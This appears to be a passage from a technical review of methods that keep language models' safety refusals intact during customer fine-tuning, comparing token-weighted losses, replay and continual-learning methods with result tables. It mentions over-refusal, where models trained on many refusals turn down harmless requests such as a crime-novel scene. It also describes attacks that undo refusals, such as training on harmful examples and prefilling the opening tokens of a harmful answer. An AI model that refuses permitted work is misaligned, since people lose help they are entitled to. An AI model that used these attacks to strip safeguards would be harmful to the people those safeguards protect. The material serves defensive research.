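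In practice, sampling is noisier than output matching. A model that complies 1% of the time will produce no compliant answers in about 37% of batches of 100. Samples can therefore easily misrepresent rare behaviour, whereas output matching uses the probability of every possible next token. Output matching also has no effect on a model that hasn't changed, as with drift correction in image generators. Dark Experience Replay brings these advantages to replay by storing the old model's scores along with the examples.

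The identity holds only if the developer samples answers at the model's own probabilities and keeps all of them. If the starting model refuses 99% of the time, deleting the occasional compliant answer changes the target to 100% refusal, which may be an improvement but no longer preserves the model's original behaviour.

The prompts matter here as well. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own correct answers to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Its scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points on average, compared with 28.9 when it learned from a much larger model's answers. Training on its own answers did not protect the model's behaviour on prompts outside the training data.

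### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

A penalty can also focus on particular positions in an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The opening largely determined the rest of the answer. An unaligned Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

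Training quickly changes these openings because an aligned model gives a very low probability to the start of a harmful answer, so the loss and the gradient are largest there. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most.

They then changed the loss to protect the openings. Their version multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by

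$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})^{\beta_t}}$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' probabilities for that token. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely than it was. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, it gets 48% of the ordinary gradient in the first position, 2% in the next four and 89% after that.

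The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

| Customisation data | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7% | 37.4% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |

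The method uses no safety prompts, so the first three rows are evidence that a constraint on the customer's own data can protect refusals indirectly. A likely reason is that the weights that control how the model begins a summary also affect how it begins a refusal. The constraint clearly helped only where safety would otherwise have dropped. It made little difference for Gemma 1.1 7B, which lost almost no safety on the same three tasks.

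A more direct remedy is to make refusals less dependent on their opening tokens. Qi and colleagues trained a model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. To protect ordinary abilities, they mixed in the original model's own answers to harmless instructions (self-generated replay). When the first five tokens of an answer were supplied, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The new model also lost less safety in later harmless customisation, though harmful examples could still undo its refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages similarly extended safety further into answers. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models.

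### Penalties on selected tokens

Two methods from 2026 restrict the penalty to a few words associated with refusing. Bach and Tran use only "I", "cannot" and "can't". Throughout the customer's data, they penalise the squared difference between the frozen and adapted models' logits (the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities) for these tokens. The table shows the share of harmful answers when they penalised only "I".

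| Model and data | Before | LoRA | LoRA with penalty on "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca, rank 16 | 0.0% | 23.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca, rank 32 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca, rank 32 | 1.4% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, 100 harmful examples | 0.0% | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 harmful examples | 12.7% | 47.3% | 13.5% |

These are strong results for such a simple penalty, but it can miss large changes in the model's output. A token's probability depends on how its score compares with the other tokens' scores. Suppose "I" has a score of 5.0 and "Sure" has 0.4, and they are the only possible openings. The model then begins with "I" 99% of the time. If training raises "Sure" to 4.6, that falls to 60%, but the penalty is still zero because the score for "I" hasn't changed. This evidently didn't happen much in Bach and Tran's tests. They also chose a larger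 $\lambda$ for riskier datasets, which a company offering fine-tuning could do only if it knew which datasets were risky.

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) select the tokens by measurement. They have an aligned model answer harmful prompts, then pick the 50 tokens whose probability in those answers most exceeds the base model's. The list includes "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma. Raising the scores of these tokens in the base model cut the success rate of attacks on it from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

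Their method, PACT, penalises KL divergence from the old model over these 50 tokens only, with more weight on the tokens that differed most. When the customer's data contain harmful answers, matching the old model may do little to restore refusal. At the tenth token of such an answer, for example, the old model's input already includes nine harmful tokens, so it may also be likely to continue the answer. PACT therefore mixes in the probabilities the old model gives when its input is the partial answer without the prompt, mostly at early positions.

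Wang and colleagues tested each component by training Qwen 2.5 7B to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The last two columns give attack success rates on two public sets of harmful requests.

| Penalty | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| KL over all tokens | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| KL over 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
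| With weights for important tokens | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| With the prompt-free reference | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| With the correction fading later in the answer | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Selecting tokens helped, but correcting the reference gave the largest gain on HarmBench, cutting the rate by 41 points. The problem with an ordinary KL penalty on harmful data may therefore come more from matching a reference model whose predictions the text has already skewed than from covering too many tokens.

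The full method also worked on mathematics data with the same share of harmful examples. It lowered HarmBench attack success from 94.5% without the penalty to 29.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 87.0% to 0.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The original Llama model answered 9.5% of the prompts harmfully, so PACT seems to have made it refuse more often. Wang and colleagues measured task accuracy and attack success but not over-refusal, so it is unknown whether the model also refuses more harmless requests. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary training did almost no damage, and PACT lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6% for little benefit.

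They also retested the constrained loss from 2024 and got much weaker results than the original study. After mathematics training with 10% harmful data, HarmBench attack success was 80.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 78.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models, data and judge all differed from those in the original study. Training length may matter too, because the multiplier $w_t$ shrinks but never reaches zero, and training ran for 7,500 steps (three passes over 5,000 examples in batches of two).

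### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning can keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away from it. In the common form for tasks with checkable answers, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Supervised training instead raises the probability of answers from a fixed dataset, however unlikely the model was to write them.

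In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B with different settings and no explicit KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on older abilities such as common sense and coding stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training.

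Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the original model. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with 0.1 and C with 0.3, and both A and B are correct. Keeping only the correct samples and rescaling gives 0.86 for A and 0.14 for B. The divergence from this new model to the old one is 0.36 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. A model trained to match a supervised dataset that always gives B would also score perfectly, but its divergence would be 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfect solution the model can represent.

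They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, using a small network trained to label digits as odd or even and to recognise clothing. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the old model, measured only on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL divergence in the opposite direction, 58% for the Fisher-weighted change in the weights and 34% for the plain sum of weight changes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% without mentioning that it comes from this small network. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

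The researchers also used the small network to test what caused the difference. When they chose supervised labels as close as possible to the original model's outputs, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers the model learns from, and a customer might get much of it by choosing training answers close to what the model would already write.

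In this study, divergence measured on the new task predicts losses in older abilities, which seems to conflict with the insurance example. But a correlation across ordinary training runs does not guarantee that any particular behaviour will follow it, and refusal was not among the older abilities tested.

Other studies give stronger evidence for reinforcement learning's advantage than for KL as its explanation. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets in their measure of forgetting. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38.5 points on average on other tasks after supervised training on general knowledge, and none after reinforcement learning. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference. The correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, though this may be partly because the analysis pooled tasks whose divergences varied widely, from under 1 to over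 1,000. Chen and colleagues also tested a form of supervised training that needed less compute, in which the model wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass and trained on the correct ones. This largely prevented the forgetting that came from using only the original model's answers.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that their model trained with reinforcement learning retained more old ability than the supervised one, despite a larger KL divergence from the original model. It also preserved about 68% of the attention heads in the original model's circuit for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised model. The KL result is evidence against Shenfeld's prediction but does not test it directly, because they measured KL on the old tasks rather than the new one and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model.

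Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report the closest test on refusals in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code and rose by 24.75 points after supervised training. They also prove that the ideal solution to the reinforcement-learning objective leaves safety unchanged if an answer's correctness is statistically independent of its safety. This independence is plausible for mathematics, but not for a reward that favours complying with every request. Their bound for other cases is weak. It allows the safety rate to change by up to 100 points if half the original answers were correct and training removes the incorrect ones.

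The averages also combine different models and training data. The average fall of 3.2 points includes a mathematics model with no safety tuning, whose rate of harmful answers on the largest test set fell from 62.6% to 38.0%. A fairer comparison starts from one model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, which answered 9.9% of that set's 1,000 requests harmfully. The rate rose to 15.7% after reinforcement learning and to 27.5% and 50.3% in two supervised versions, though these were trained on different data. On four smaller test sets, reinforcement learning changed the rate by no more than 2.5 points.

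## Replaying safety data: original, public or self-generated

Replay means mixing examples of behaviour worth keeping into the customisation data and training on everything with the ordinary loss. It needs no extra penalty and no reference model in memory during training, so a developer can often add it by changing only the data file. Researchers have used it to counter the loss of skills, the loss of refusals and emergent misalignment. For refusals, how well it works depends heavily on whether the examples come from the model's original alignment data, a public safety dataset or the model itself.

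### The procedure and the weight it implies

A developer who wants to preserve refusals this way has three things to do:

1. Build a store of prompts and answers, mostly harmful requests with refusals, often with some harmless requests and helpful answers as well.
2. Choose the share $r$ of the training examples that will come from the store.
3. Shuffle these into the customer's examples and fine-tune as usual.

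The share plays the same part as $\lambda$ in DreamBooth's two-term loss. If each example counts equally, the average loss is

$$(1-r)\,L_{\text{task}}+r\,L_{\text{replay}}=(1-r)\Big[L_{\text{task}}+\frac{r}{1-r}\,L_{\text{replay}}\Big]$$

The factor outside the brackets only rescales the whole loss, so the effective weight of replay is $r/(1-r)$. A share of 10% gives a weight of 0.11, 30% gives 0.43, and 50% gives 1, the weight Ruiz and colleagues used in DreamBooth.

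A weight of 0.11 can be enough because the safety examples and the customer's examples usually have different prompts, so the model can fit both, as in the toy model of DreamBooth. The weight matters more when the customer's data contain harmful answers.

Training examples rarely count equally, because many training programs average the loss over tokens. A refusal may run to 50 tokens, while the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter. In a batch of nine such questions and one replayed refusal, the refusal supplies 50 of the 59 response tokens, so replay outweighs the task by more than five to one.

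The loss can also set the weight directly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored 500 examples alongside 5,000 task examples, which would normally give the stored examples a weight of 0.1. But they averaged the loss separately for each kind of example and weighted the two averages equally, so replay counted as much as the task in any batch that contained it. This may be one reason training on stored refusals changed their models so much.

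### Adding safety examples to instruction data

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a few safety examples can have a large effect. They started from pretrained models with no safety training, so the examples taught refusals rather than preserving them. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into instructions and write safe answers, and reviewed the answers by hand. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

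Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or about 2% to 5% of the training mix, made the models substantially less harmful and barely changed their scores on three standard benchmarks. With 2,000 examples, however, the model was overly cautious in response to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts.

The phrasing of the stored requests also mattered. Models trained on questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. If a change of grammar weakens the protection, stored requests that differ from future ones in subject or style may protect even less.

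### Lisa: alternating between safety and task data

Instead of shuffling the two kinds of data together, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between them. By default, the program trains on safety data for 100 steps, then on the customer's data for 900, and repeats the cycle. Each phase also has a penalty on moving away from the weights at the end of the previous phase:

$$\tilde w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\ L_{\text{safety}}(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2$$

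$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\ L_{\text{task}}(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-\tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after the last task phase, $\tilde w_{t+1}$ for those after the next safety phase, and $\rho$ for the strength of the penalty. This is weight anchoring, except that the anchor moves at every switch between phases.

A model with a single weight shows why alternating between safety and task training needs the penalty. Suppose the safety loss is $\tfrac12w^2$, lowest at 0, and the task loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, lowest at 1. The best compromise is 0.5. If each phase runs to completion without a penalty, the weight swings between 0 and 1. The customer receives the model after a task phase, when the weight is 1, so the safety phases have no effect on the final model. With a penalty strength of $\rho=1$, the weight ends up swinging between 0.33 and 0.67, and with $\rho=9$,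 between 0.47 and 0.53.

Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Llama 2 7B, which they had first aligned with safe examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The customer's task was to classify the sentiment of sentences. A moderation model checked the answers to unseen malicious instructions, and the harmful score is the share it flagged.

| Method | Harmful score, clean data | Harmful score, 10% harmful data | Task accuracy, 10% harmful data |
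|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| Mixing in safety data | 33.8% | 43.9% | 95.2% |
| Alternation only | 34.3% | 49.0% | 95.2% |
| Distance penalty only | 31.4% | 32.3% | 87.3% |
| Lisa (both) | 34.9% | 40.2% | 94.8% |

When the data contained harmful examples, Lisa did better than ordinary mixing, though it took about 8% more training time than ordinary fine-tuning. Most of its protection seems to come from the distance penalty, because alternation alone lowered the harmful score by less than 3 points. The penalty alone was even safer than the full method but lowered accuracy by almost 8 points. Adding the safety phases let the model learn the task properly while keeping some of that safety.

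Lisa brought no benefit on clean data, but ordinary fine-tuning did hardly any damage there. It gave a harmful score of 34.6%, compared with 34.0% after training on safety data alone. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about accidental forgetting.

### GR-SAP: generating the missing data

Huang and colleagues could replay the data they had used for alignment. Customers usually can't, because developers rarely release their alignment data, even when they publish the model's weights. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, replace the missing data with examples that the model generates itself:

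1. They tell the model that it refused a request on safety grounds in some area, such as theft or hate speech, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the first words of its reply, so that the model continues by inventing a request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 areas, giving about 19,500 requests.
2. They put each request to the model in a fresh conversation and record its answer.
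3. They filter the requests. They drop those that a small language model finds unusually easy or hard to predict, those that nearly duplicate another, and those too far from the intended subject.
4. WildGuard, a model trained to spot harmful answers, checks what remains. Where it flags an answer, they replace the answer with one generated from a prompt that calls the request harmful and asks for a refusal.
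5. They make 10% of the training examples replay, with equal numbers of rewritten and unchanged answers where possible.

Steps 1 to 4 take about 13 minutes on one H100 chip, and the results can serve many customisations of the same model.

Fang and colleagues customised four models on five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and medical exam questions. Their harmful score is the share of answers that WildGuard flagged, averaged over four safety test sets. The table shows averages over the five tasks, with three runs of each. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, and both also made up 10% of the mix.

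| Model | Before | No replay | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.39% | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25% | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

After customisation with GR-SAP, every model had a lower harmful score than before. Compared with customisation without replay, GR-SAP cut harmful answers by nine-tenths for Llama 3, the largest proportional reduction, but by only about a third for Qwen 2.5. Before customisation, Qwen's failures were mostly on one test set, WildJailbreak, where it answered 41.5% of requests harmfully. That set includes disguised requests, which the generated requests may not resemble. But Llama 3's score on the same set fell below 1% during mathematics training, so any such mismatch can't fully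 explain the difference between the two models.

For Mistral, Aegis did slightly better than GR-SAP, though by less than the typical variation between runs. GR-SAP also lowered Mistral's average accuracy on the pronoun task from 82.4% to 73.1%, with large differences between runs. For the other three models, accuracy rarely fell by more than a percentage point.

OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose developers released the alignment data, so Fang and colleagues could replay the original safety examples for comparison. The harmful score was 0.60% with the original data and 0.50% with GR-SAP. The two seem equally good on this test, but it is an easy one, because training without replay raised the score only to 0.95%.

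### Why public safety data can make a model less safe

Llama 3's harmful score was five times as high when Fang and colleagues mixed in BeaverTails as when they used no safety data, even though they had already removed the examples that the dataset labelled unsafe.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found the same problem with much less safety data. They trained Llama 3 8B on seven tasks with LoRA, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives the average attack success rate, which was 20.2% without safety data.

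| How they chose or changed the examples | BeaverTails | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Longest answers | 50.2% | 53.7% |
| Answers rewritten by Llama 3 itself | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

The second row suggests that long answers are the problem. Randomly chosen Aegis examples protected the model well, but the longest ones made it far less safe. Refusals tend to be short, whereas a long answer is more likely to discuss the request. Such an answer can count as safe because it reveals nothing dangerous, yet still teach the model to begin answering. Refusals depend heavily on their first few tokens, so that may be enough to undo them. BeaverTails probably contains many such answers, although neither team checked this directly.

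Using BeaverTails answers rewritten by Llama 3 avoided the damage caused by the originals but gave no protection. The rewritten Aegis answers worked less well than the originals. Examples in the model's own style are therefore safer to use, as with the class pictures in image personalisation, but style alone does not preserve refusals.

The choice of stored prompts also matters. Zhang and colleagues sorted harmful prompts from Aegis by whether the model already refused them, then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models they tested, training on prompts the model had answered harmfully gave lower attack success rates than training on prompts it already refused.

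DataRx turns this into a method for choosing examples. It separately averages the model's internal representations of 100 refusals and of 100 harmful answers, and scores any other answer by how much closer it is to the refusal average than to the harmful one. For each request in the public dataset, it subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the dataset's answer, and keeps the requests with the largest differences. For example, if the dataset's answer scores 0.3 and the model's own answer scores −0.2, the difference is 0.5. If the model already refuses with a score of 0.3, the difference is zero and the example ranks low.

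### Rewriting answers goes beyond preserving the prior

DataRx chooses examples that contradict what the model would have done, so it corrects the prior rather than preserving it. GR-SAP does much the same, though Fang and colleagues present it as a way to preserve alignment. They tested each stage of their method, and the results for Llama 3 clearly show the difference between correcting the prior and preserving it.

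| Replay data | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28% |
| The model's answers, unfiltered | 5.91% |
| After filtering the requests | 5.99% |
| After also removing unsafe answers | 4.99% |
| After rewriting unsafe answers instead | 0.58% |

Llama 3 scored 3.73% before customisation, and perfect preservation would have restored that score. Replaying the model's own answers recovered only 0.37 of the 2.55 points lost, which is within the variation between runs. Nearly all of GR-SAP's benefit for this model came from the rewritten answers, which taught it to refuse requests it used to grant. The rewritten answers make up as much as half of the replay data, though WildGuard usually flagged fewer than 10% of the model's answers.

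Rewriting may be what a developer wants, but it replaces the original model's judgement with WildGuard's. In one of the published examples, Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Fang and colleagues treat this as a failure, though many novelists would call it reasonable. The researchers did not measure over-refusal, so it is unknown how many harmless requests the retrained models refuse. WildGuard selected the training data and also judged the final answers, so the scores partly measure how well the models learned to satisfy that classifier.

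Training on supplied refusals can make a model safer than the original, even when the original already refused every harmful request in the store. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful prompts that the original model had refused, and trained on refusals from a public dataset. Mistral still became far safer than before customisation, whereas matching the original model's outputs on the same store kept it close to the original. The stored refusals seem to have taught Mistral to refuse in general, which led to some over-refusal.

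### Is the generated data a good stand-in?

Fang and colleagues support their method with a mathematical argument that generated data can stand in for the original alignment data. The first part is an exact identity. The KL divergence from the original dataset to the generated one is the sum of two mismatches:

$$D(\text{data})=D(\text{requests})+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(\text{answers to }x)\big]$$

The average is over requests $x$ in the original data. Suppose half of the original requests concern malware and half fraud, while the model generates 20% malware and 80% fraud. The request mismatch is

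$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8}=0.22$$

Suppose also that 99% of the answers to malware requests in the original data are refusals, but only 60% of the model's are, a divergence of 0.46 nats. Malware requests make up half of the original requests, so if the model's answers to fraud requests match the original ones, this adds 0.23 nats and brings the total to 0.45.

The second part builds on earlier work and gives an upper bound on how much safety a model can lose when it trains on such data. The bound grows with both mismatches and shrinks as replay is given more weight. It contains unspecified constants, so it can't be used to predict how much safety a particular model will lose.

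The argument is reassuring only if both mismatches are small, as Fang and colleagues say they are. Their evidence is MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. Compared with OLMo 2's original safety data, the generated requests scored 0.455, and the requests together with their answers scored 0.646. Three public safety datasets averaged 0.293 and 0.244 on the same two comparisons. The generated data are clearly the closest, but 0.455 is far from 1. The formula also uses a different measure, a divergence with no upper limit, which is infinite if the original data include a kind of request that the model never generates.

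No one has directly measured the answer mismatch. Fang and colleagues argue that it is negligible because language models are powerful enough to fit their alignment data. But Llama 3 gave enough unsafe answers to requests it had generated itself that correcting them changed the result tenfold. Unless Meta's alignment data contained similar answers, Llama 3 did not fit those data perfectly. The formula also assumes that replay uses the model's answers uncorrected, and with Llama 3 that version barely worked.

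More replay does not reliably help either, although giving replay more weight tightens the limit on how much safety can be lost. After mathematics training, Llama 3's harmful score on WildJailbreak was 0.86% with 10% replay and 8.07% with 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much generated data adds noise. There may also have been too few rewritten answers to fill the higher shares, so that the model's unchanged answers pulled it back towards its original score of 10.5%.

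### Jupiter-N: replay in a released model

Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes replay in a much larger model that Locai Labs released publicly. Jupiter-N is a version of NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight model Nemotron 3 Super, customised to teach it Welsh and British culture and make it better at command-line tasks. NVIDIA published Nemotron's training data, so Drayson could combine original and self-generated replay. The mix included 15,000 examples from the original instruction-following data and about 10,300 answers and reasoning traces that Nemotron generated. Together they made up 22% of the examples, a weight of 0.28 if all examples count equally.

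Drayson first tested the mix on a 4-billion-parameter version of Nemotron. Customisation without self-generated replay lowered the model's instruction-following score from 88.7% to 86.1%, and adding replay brought it back to 88.2%. The mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% and did not recover. Other training settings also changed between these runs, so the comparison is only rough.

The safety measurement for the full model comes from AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents. With step-by-step reasoning off, the rate of harmful task completion was 78.6% for Nemotron and 73.4% for Jupiter-N. With reasoning on, it was 55.4% and 53.8%. Customisation evidently did not make the model more willing to carry out such tasks, but the differences amount to about six and two tasks, too few to establish an improvement.

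Replay may not have caused this result, because Drayson did not train a full-sized version without it, and none of the replay data was chosen to preserve refusals. Nemotron also completed most of the harmful tasks before customisation, so it had little safe behaviour for replay to preserve.

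## Head-to-head tests on refusals

Most of the experiments described so far used different models, training data and judges, so their attack success rates can't show which technique protects refusals best. Two studies compared several techniques under the same conditions. Alssum and colleagues tested six in December 2025 and recommended Dark Experience Replay (DER). In October 2026, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that DER left Mistral 7B answering almost half of the harmful requests they sent it. The two results are compatible, because DER preserves the starting model's behaviour and the teams started from very different models.

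### Dark Experience Replay

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, introduced DER for image classifiers. The developer stores a small set of old inputs. With each input $x$ they also store $z$, the model's logits (its scores before softmax). Training on the new task then adds a penalty for moving away from those logits:

$$L_{\text{DER}}=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\lVert h_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2$$

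Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. In a language model, each stored prompt comes with an answer, and the penalty compares the logits for every possible next token at each position in that answer. DER therefore matches outputs on stored prompts, whereas Learning without Forgetting matches them on the new task's data.

A variant called DER++ also trains on the stored answer $y$ in the ordinary way:

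$$L_{\text{DER++}}=L_{\text{DER}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

With $\beta=0$ this is plain DER, and with $\alpha=0$ it is ordinary replay.

Buzzega and colleagues match logits instead of probabilities because softmax squashes large differences between logits into small differences between probabilities. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and training raises the probability of complying from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL divergence measured from the old model is only 0.01 nats. But if the whole change comes from the logit for complying, that logit has risen by 9.2, which gives a squared error of 85. Matching logits can therefore penalise a shift towards harmful answers while they are still rare.

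In the original method, the store fills up during training, so its logits come from several past versions of the model. Both refusal studies instead compute all the logits before customisation, using the reference model.

### A-GEM

A-GEM also keeps a store of old examples but never trains on them directly. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, use the store to check each training step. They compute the gradient $g$ for the new task and the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ for a random batch of stored examples. If the dot product of the two is negative, a step that improves the new task would make the model worse on the stored batch. They then remove the conflicting part:

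$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g^{\top}g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^{\top}g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

For example, let $g=(3,-4)$ and $g_{\text{ref}}=(0,2)$. The dot product is −8, and the formula gives $\tilde g=(3,0)$. The model still learns in the first direction, and a small enough step leaves the loss on the stored batch almost unchanged. When the dot product is zero or positive, $g$ stays as it is.

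An older method, GEM, imposes a separate constraint for every past task, which requires solving an optimisation problem at each step. A-GEM is much faster because it has a single constraint on the average loss, but this means one kind of refusal can get worse as long as others improve. Unlike DER, A-GEM also doesn't pull the model back towards its old outputs, so damage that the constraint misses can remain.

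### One customisation, seven ways

Alssum and colleagues aligned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The team then used LoRA to customise the aligned model for school mathematics, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, or Python programming. Methods that need stored safety examples received 250 for mathematics or sentiment and 500 for programming, equal to 5% of the task data.

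The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three public sets of harmful requests, with the task score in brackets. All figures are percentages. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, classified the answers.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 (24.8) | 6.2 (95.4) | 46.4 (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8 (23.8) | 1.6 (92.2) | 8.7 (8.5) |
| MagMax | 16.0 (22.8) | 2.2 (90.4) | 9.3 (14.6) |
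| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 (20.4) | 2.1 (94.5) | 4.3 (18.9) |
| A-GEM | 0.9 (22.6) | 1.6 (95.4) | 0.4 (20.7) |
| DER | 0.5 (22.0) | 0.7 (94.4) | 0.5 (18.9) |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 (22.0) | 0.2 (87.3) | 0.0 (20.1) |

Refresh Learning replays stored examples, but before each training step it makes the model unlearn a little so that it doesn't memorise too much. It was the safest method but lost 8 points on sentiment.

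The three methods that store safety examples protected refusals best, with attack success rates below 2% on every task. On this harmless data, A-GEM did about as well as DER and had slightly better task scores. The 2.8 points that DER lost on mathematics amount to 14 problems out of 500.

EWC and MagMax, which work on the weights, did worse on both counts. EWC barely restricted the learning of mathematics and left an attack success rate of 44.8%. On programming, it reduced the rate to 8.7% but cut the task score by more than half. Its penalty was evidently too weak for mathematics and too strong for programming, so a company would find it hard to offer EWC as a standard safeguard for any customer's data.

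The surprising result is from Learning without Forgetting, which uses no safety examples. Alssum and colleagues' version keeps the last hidden layer close to its old values on the customer's data, so it resembles the "Less Forgetting Learning" that Li and Hoiem tested on image classifiers. Matching the model's internal state on mathematics problems evidently also preserved most of its refusals, but it lowered the mathematics score by 4.4 points.

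### With harmful examples mixed in

The team then replaced part of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers. The table gives results for mathematics as percentages. The over-refusal rate is averaged over three sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, measured when 10% of the customer's data was harmful.

| Method | Attack success, 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful | Task score, 10% harmful | Over-refusal |
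|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 | 20.4 | 3.0 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| DER | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 14.4 |

Even when nearly a third of the data was harmful, DER kept the attack success rate below 5% and still scored 20.6% in mathematics. Learning without Forgetting seems to hold up when 10% of the data is harmful, but fails at higher proportions. This may be because it compares the models on the customer's data, where harmful examples push the model towards compliance and there are no stored refusals to counteract them.

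However, the 10% result for Learning without Forgetting is somewhat suspect. In the main results, its attack success rates and task scores on mathematics and sentiment are identical to the decimal for clean data and 10% harmful data, as is its attack success rate on programming. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, so a copying error seems likely, and the collapse may begin below 20% harmful data. If the over-refusal figure of 3.0% came from the same model, it is doubtful too.

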